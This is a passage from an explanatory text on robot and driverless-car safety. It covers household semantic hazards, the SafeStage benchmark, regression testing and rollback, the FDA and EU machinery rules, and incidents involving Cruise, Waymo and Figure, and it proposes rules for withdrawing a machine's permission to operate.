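A lawsuit against Figure, a Californian humanoid maker that also wants to put robots in homes, shows how little outsiders can check. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in November 2025. He alleged that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct written safety complaints. According to the lawsuit, he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had already cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that Figure had weakened a safety plan after presenting it to investors.

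Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It called the allegations falsehoods and promised to discredit them in court.

The lawsuit does not establish that the robots were unsafe or that Figure retaliated. Part of the dispute is about how hard the robot hits, which engineers can measure. If humanoid makers published impact tests by an outside laboratory, customers would not have to choose between a company's account and a former employee's. The case is also a reason to let safety engineers report to someone outside the management that wants to launch the product.

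### When the task itself is dangerous

The limits on force and distance protect people from the robot's body, but not from a badly chosen task. A household robot told to clean the kitchen could mix bleach with a cleaner containing ammonia. Sinha and colleagues use this example to show that instructions carry unstated expectations. The robot could fill the room with poisonous gas even while pouring slowly, touching nobody and staying two metres from everyone.

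They call this kind of protection semantic safety, because it depends on what objects are and what people will do with them. Other hazards of this kind include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a heater. A protective stop helps little here, because the harm may begin after the robot has left the room. A list of forbidden actions helps with known dangers, but Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every danger.

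Checking the robot's plan is not enough either. A general-purpose model may describe a safe plan and then carry out a different motion, such as crushing a bag of crisps when the plan was to pick it up gently. The danger can also depend on an earlier job. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, is called away while rinsing it, and later uses the same cloth on a pale chair. If the cloth had bleach on it and the next job involved ammonia, reusing it could hurt someone.

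One 2026 benchmark, Luo and colleagues' SafeStage, tests whether robots notice hazards that arise from the objects around them. It contains 97 simulated tasks:

| When the danger should change the robot's behaviour | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before it moves the target | 27 | Removing a puzzle cube that supports a smartphone and a can |
| While it moves | 40 | Carrying a dumbbell near a pair of glasses |
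| After it finishes | 30 | Leaving an orange where it rolls off its plate |

Every task has at least one safe solution and at least one dangerous shortcut that also reaches the goal. For the last group, the simulation runs for five more seconds after the robot succeeds, to check whether anything falls. The software counts contacts as light as 0.1 newtons if they last for several frames. This threshold is 1/1,500 of the force limit in the earlier forearm example, because a touch that is harmless to a person can still topple a glass.

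Luo and colleagues tested four robot policies with an ordinary instruction, a general safety warning and a warning about the specific hazard. The policies often completed a task while breaking its safety condition, and different policies tended to fail at different points.

SafeStage uses a simulated arm, and its hazards are mostly things that fall, collide or spill. A policy could pass all 97 tasks and still mix the wrong chemicals. Until tests cover such mistakes well, a household can reduce the risk by limiting what the robot can reach. For example, the robot could handle laundry and plastic dishes while cleaning products and medicines stay in a locked cupboard.

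## When must permission be reviewed or withdrawn?

A permission covers one version of a machine in one setting, so the owner has to decide after each change how much of the old evidence still applies. The owner also has to decide after an incident whether the machine should keep its permission.

### Which evidence survives a change

For the warehouse robot, six kinds of change affect different parts of the evidence:

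| Change | Evidence that usually survives | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Update to conventional software | Everything the update cannot affect | The affected functions, then a short run of the whole robot |
| Retrained network | Braking distances, scanner tests, speed cap | All of the network's behaviour, first in simulation and then in the closed aisle |
| Learning during operation | Evidence for protections the learning cannot alter | A frozen copy, at regular intervals, as if it were a retrained network |
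| New hardware | Tests that don't depend on the new part | Stopping distance and contact force after a change in weight; the network's behaviour after a change of camera |
| Changed surroundings | Circuit checks and the speed cap | Braking on a new floor; cameras and network under new lamps; the whole argument about people if visitors arrive |
| Larger fleet | Tests of a single robot | Radio traffic, processing delays and the supervisor's workload |

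Learning during operation is the hardest to approve, because a robot that adjusts itself every night may behave slightly differently the next day. Learning can also hide wear. If the brakes weaken and the network learns to slow down earlier, nobody may notice until an emergency stop takes too long. The owner can avoid most of these problems by collecting data from the robots, retraining a copy of the network elsewhere and releasing it only after tests.

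### Checking that a new version has not lost anything

In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests on a new version to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. They often expect identical outputs from conventional software, but a retrained network gives slightly different outputs almost everywhere, so they have to compare how each encounter ends instead.

Suppose the owner replays 10,000 recorded encounters in simulation. The old version of the controller mishandles 200 and the new one 150. The new version fixes 120 of the old mistakes but makes 70 new ones. If many of those 70 involve people crouching, the owner should reject the update despite the better total. Engineers should also keep some encounters out of training, because a network trained on the test cases can do well on them without improving at similar ones.

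Faults can appear in parts of the software that nobody changed. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature could make a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drive on to get out of the bus's way, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A test of the predictions alone could easily have missed this. A more useful test would have put a car in front of a stopped bus and checked that it stayed there until the bus had finished loading.

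### Gradual release and rollback

An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few machines first. This works better for common faults than for rare ones. If an update causes a dangerous mistake once every 500 robot-hours on average, one robot has only an 8% chance of revealing it in a 40-hour week. Two robots working those hours would need about 19 weeks to have a 95% chance. The small release still exposes fewer people to a faulty robot while the evidence accumulates.

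Waymo's August release reached most of its driverless cars in mid-September, and the first violation that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. No sign of the fault had apparently appeared during the smaller release before that.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The owner should rehearse it, because old software may not work with a new camera or map. The previous version may also have a known fault, which is often why someone replaced it. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault with a new release, which it deployed in steps between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known violation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked whether and when Waymo had withdrawn the earlier software, and whether modified parts could be exchanged with earlier versions. An operator should have those answers ready before releasing an update.

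### Changes approved in advance

Requiring full reapproval for every update would discourage companies from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

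For the warehouse robot, such a plan might allow retraining on new types of plastic box. The updated controller would have to pass a fixed set of tests, including some the developers had never seen, and run on one robot for 200 hours. The plan would not cover glass containers or a higher speed. This approach suits learned software well if the tests measure what matters. If they counted only the boxes picked up, an update could pass even if it made the robot drive closer to people.

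### Europe's rules from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a machinery directive that has applied since 2009. Its main requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Makers can assess compliance themselves for most machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A similar rule covers machines with such systems built in.

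The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Makers must also enable the machine to record its safety-related decisions and keep those records for a year. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the maker of a network that stops learning before sale may argue that these requirements don't apply. They would not cover the warehouse robot's conventional scanner, but a humanoid that relies on a network to detect people is much harder to classify.

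The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates or increases a danger, and that requires certain new protective measures. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. Because the definition excludes planned changes, manufacturers have a reason to describe future updates before sale, somewhat as they do under the FDA's plans.

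As of July 2026, the official text listed one amendment and one correction, neither of which postponed the start beyond January 2027. Separately, the EU's AI Act would have applied its own high-risk rules directly to machinery, but *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from those rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation, so outside assessment could begin more than a year before the AI-specific safeguards.

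Ståhl and Romani, who write from a trade union perspective, imagine a forklift whose learned emergency brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The records kept under the Machinery Regulation would help an investigator, but they are meant for national authorities, so the driver may never see them.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the car's sensors had not detected her there. The car needed to stay still until someone had checked beneath it, even though pulling over is normally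 a way to reach a safe state.

Cruise employees tried to show federal regulators a video the next day, but the part showing the dragging did not play. They supplied the full video later that day, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports that day and on 11 October. It first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to complete steps set by the DMV before it could apply for reinstatement. Cruise itself halted driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Chapman's *NHTSA* (2024).

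Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, it had to report every 90 days on its mileage in each postal area, its software updates and its traffic violations. It also had to report the benchmarks it would meet before expanding and the benchmarks that would make it cut back. That amounts to a stage plan with withdrawal conditions, which NHTSA obtained only after the crash. The plan was never tested on driverless cars, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, before driverless rides resumed.

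### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around one. The Austin school district then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had complied (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

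In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles over illegal passing of school buses. In the United States, a recall can be a software update, and Waymo had already installed this one, so the cars kept operating. Waymo said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that a school district had counted five more violations after Waymo said it had updated the software.

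A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five human drivers. The software had correctly stopped the car and sent the right query, so Waymo needed to check its assistants' training and displays as well as its code.

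In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations it had identified happened after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is strong evidence that the repair did not end the problem, but the rate of violations may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the repaired software ran for more than 20 school weeks before the summer. Even if the repair had halved the weekly rate, most violations would have happened after it.

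To calculate the incident rate, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses. It asked Waymo for this figure in December 2025, but the public can't check the answer. The agency's public filing also hides the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo reports no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes a long summer holiday, and police don't cite every violation.

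### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had left a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large vehicle. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the Waymo car's speed before braking as 17 miles per hour. The limit was 25, but the car was about 12 metres past a zone with a limit of 15. The girl had minor injuries. Ramesh reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked to below 6 miles per hour before impact, and an attentive human driver would have hit her at a higher speed in the company's model.

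NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a different question, whether the car was already driving too fast for a street full of children. The physics explains why this matters. If a car brakes at a constant rate $a$ over a distance $d$, its speed at impact satisfies

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

Braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduces the squared speed by 253. At 15 miles per hour the squared speed is 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. From 25 miles per hour, the legal limit, it would have slowed only to about 19 before hitting her. These figures assume that the car and the girl were in the same positions when braking began. Waymo could be right that its car reacted better than a person would have, but its cars may still need to drive more slowly outside schools.

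Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB announced a restriction on Waymo's service after the collision. NHTSA asked for details of the car's behaviour near schools, but the answers appear to be redacted in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause in its preliminary findings of March. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's school-bus investigation, announced on the day of the collision, to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). An operator therefore needs to decide for itself, before such an investigation ends, whether its cars should slow down near schools.

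### Withdrawing part of a permission

Waymo has imposed narrower restrictions in other cases. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs into closed motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The next day, Waymo restricted motorway driving again until it could find and address the causes, as Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning its cars to motorways on 25 June.

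The first repair covered planned closures that were already on a map, but preventing the second set of failures required better recognition of cones and construction. This is a good reason to test a repair on related situations before restoring authority. NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy for cars that might drive into flooded roads, while Waymo developed a full one.

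Both responses withdrew permission where the evidence no longer supported it and left the rest of the service running. The Austin district asked for a similar restriction during certain hours, which would have been a sensible precaution until the repair had its own track record.

### Writing a withdrawal rule

The owner of the warehouse robots could write these rules before stage 5 begins. The figures are invented:

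| Event | Immediate response | Before authority returns |
|---|---|---|
| Contact above the force limit | All twelve robots park | Engineers find the cause, and the robots repeat stage 2 |
| A separate camera records someone the scanner missed | All twelve robots leave shared aisles | Engineers reproduce the miss and show that the repair detects similar cases |
| 30 close passes in 200 hours | Top speed returns to 0.3 m/s | Close passes return to the forecast, and tests explain the increase |
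| A shift without camera footage | The affected robot parks | The camera works again, and the missing hours don't count as evidence |

A threshold for frequent events should allow for chance variation. If the owner expects 20 close passes in 200 hours, the count will reach a limit of 30 about 2% of the time when the true rate hasn't changed, and about 96% of the time when it has doubled. A serious injury is too important to allow for chance, so one should be enough to stop the fleet.

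The operator must not control all the evidence. Cruise's first written reports omitted the fact regulators most needed. The bus in the January incident in Austin had its own cameras, so the evidence did not depend on Waymo's. The warehouse could send footage from a separate camera to both the manager and a worker representative. Regulators also need penalties large enough to matter. NHTSA warned Waymo that failing to answer its school-bus questions could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

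Someone must also have the power to act on the evidence. The Austin district could ask Waymo to stop but could not force it to. The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations but cannot enforce them (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). California's DMV, by contrast, could suspend Cruise at once. In the warehouse, the shift safety officer should be able to park every robot without asking the manager whose delivery targets depend on them.

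Finally, the fleet needs a safe way to stop. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco and the company suspended service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A taxi company may need one order that stops cars immediately and another that sends them to park after their current trips. The warehouse robots should put down their boxes and park away from exits, unless moving is the danger. The owner should practise both orders before an emergency.

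### When the replacement is more dangerous

Withdrawing permission can cause harm if people switch to something more dangerous. According to Waymo's own figures, average human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars. If a fleet that drives 3 million miles a week stopped and human drivers covered the same distance, there would be about nine more injury crashes a week. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because some passengers would walk, take a bus or stay at home, and human drivers would not need to replace the miles the taxis drive empty.

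A narrow restriction does much less harm. Suppose a pause at school times in one city moves 20,000 miles a week to human drivers. By the same calculation, this would cause about one extra injury crash every 16 weeks. A regulator could reasonably accept that for a few weeks while engineers test a repair, but should hesitate to keep the pause for years.

A good average safety record also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. If the company can repair its cars or keep them away from school buses, the fair comparison is with the safer service it could run as well as with human drivers. Who bears the risk matters too, because a child getting off a bus gains little from fewer crashes elsewhere in the city. The warehouse owner faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If parking the robots means tired staff will carry heavy boxes or drive forklifts all night, the owner should plan for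 extra staff or slower deliveries before anyone has to order it.
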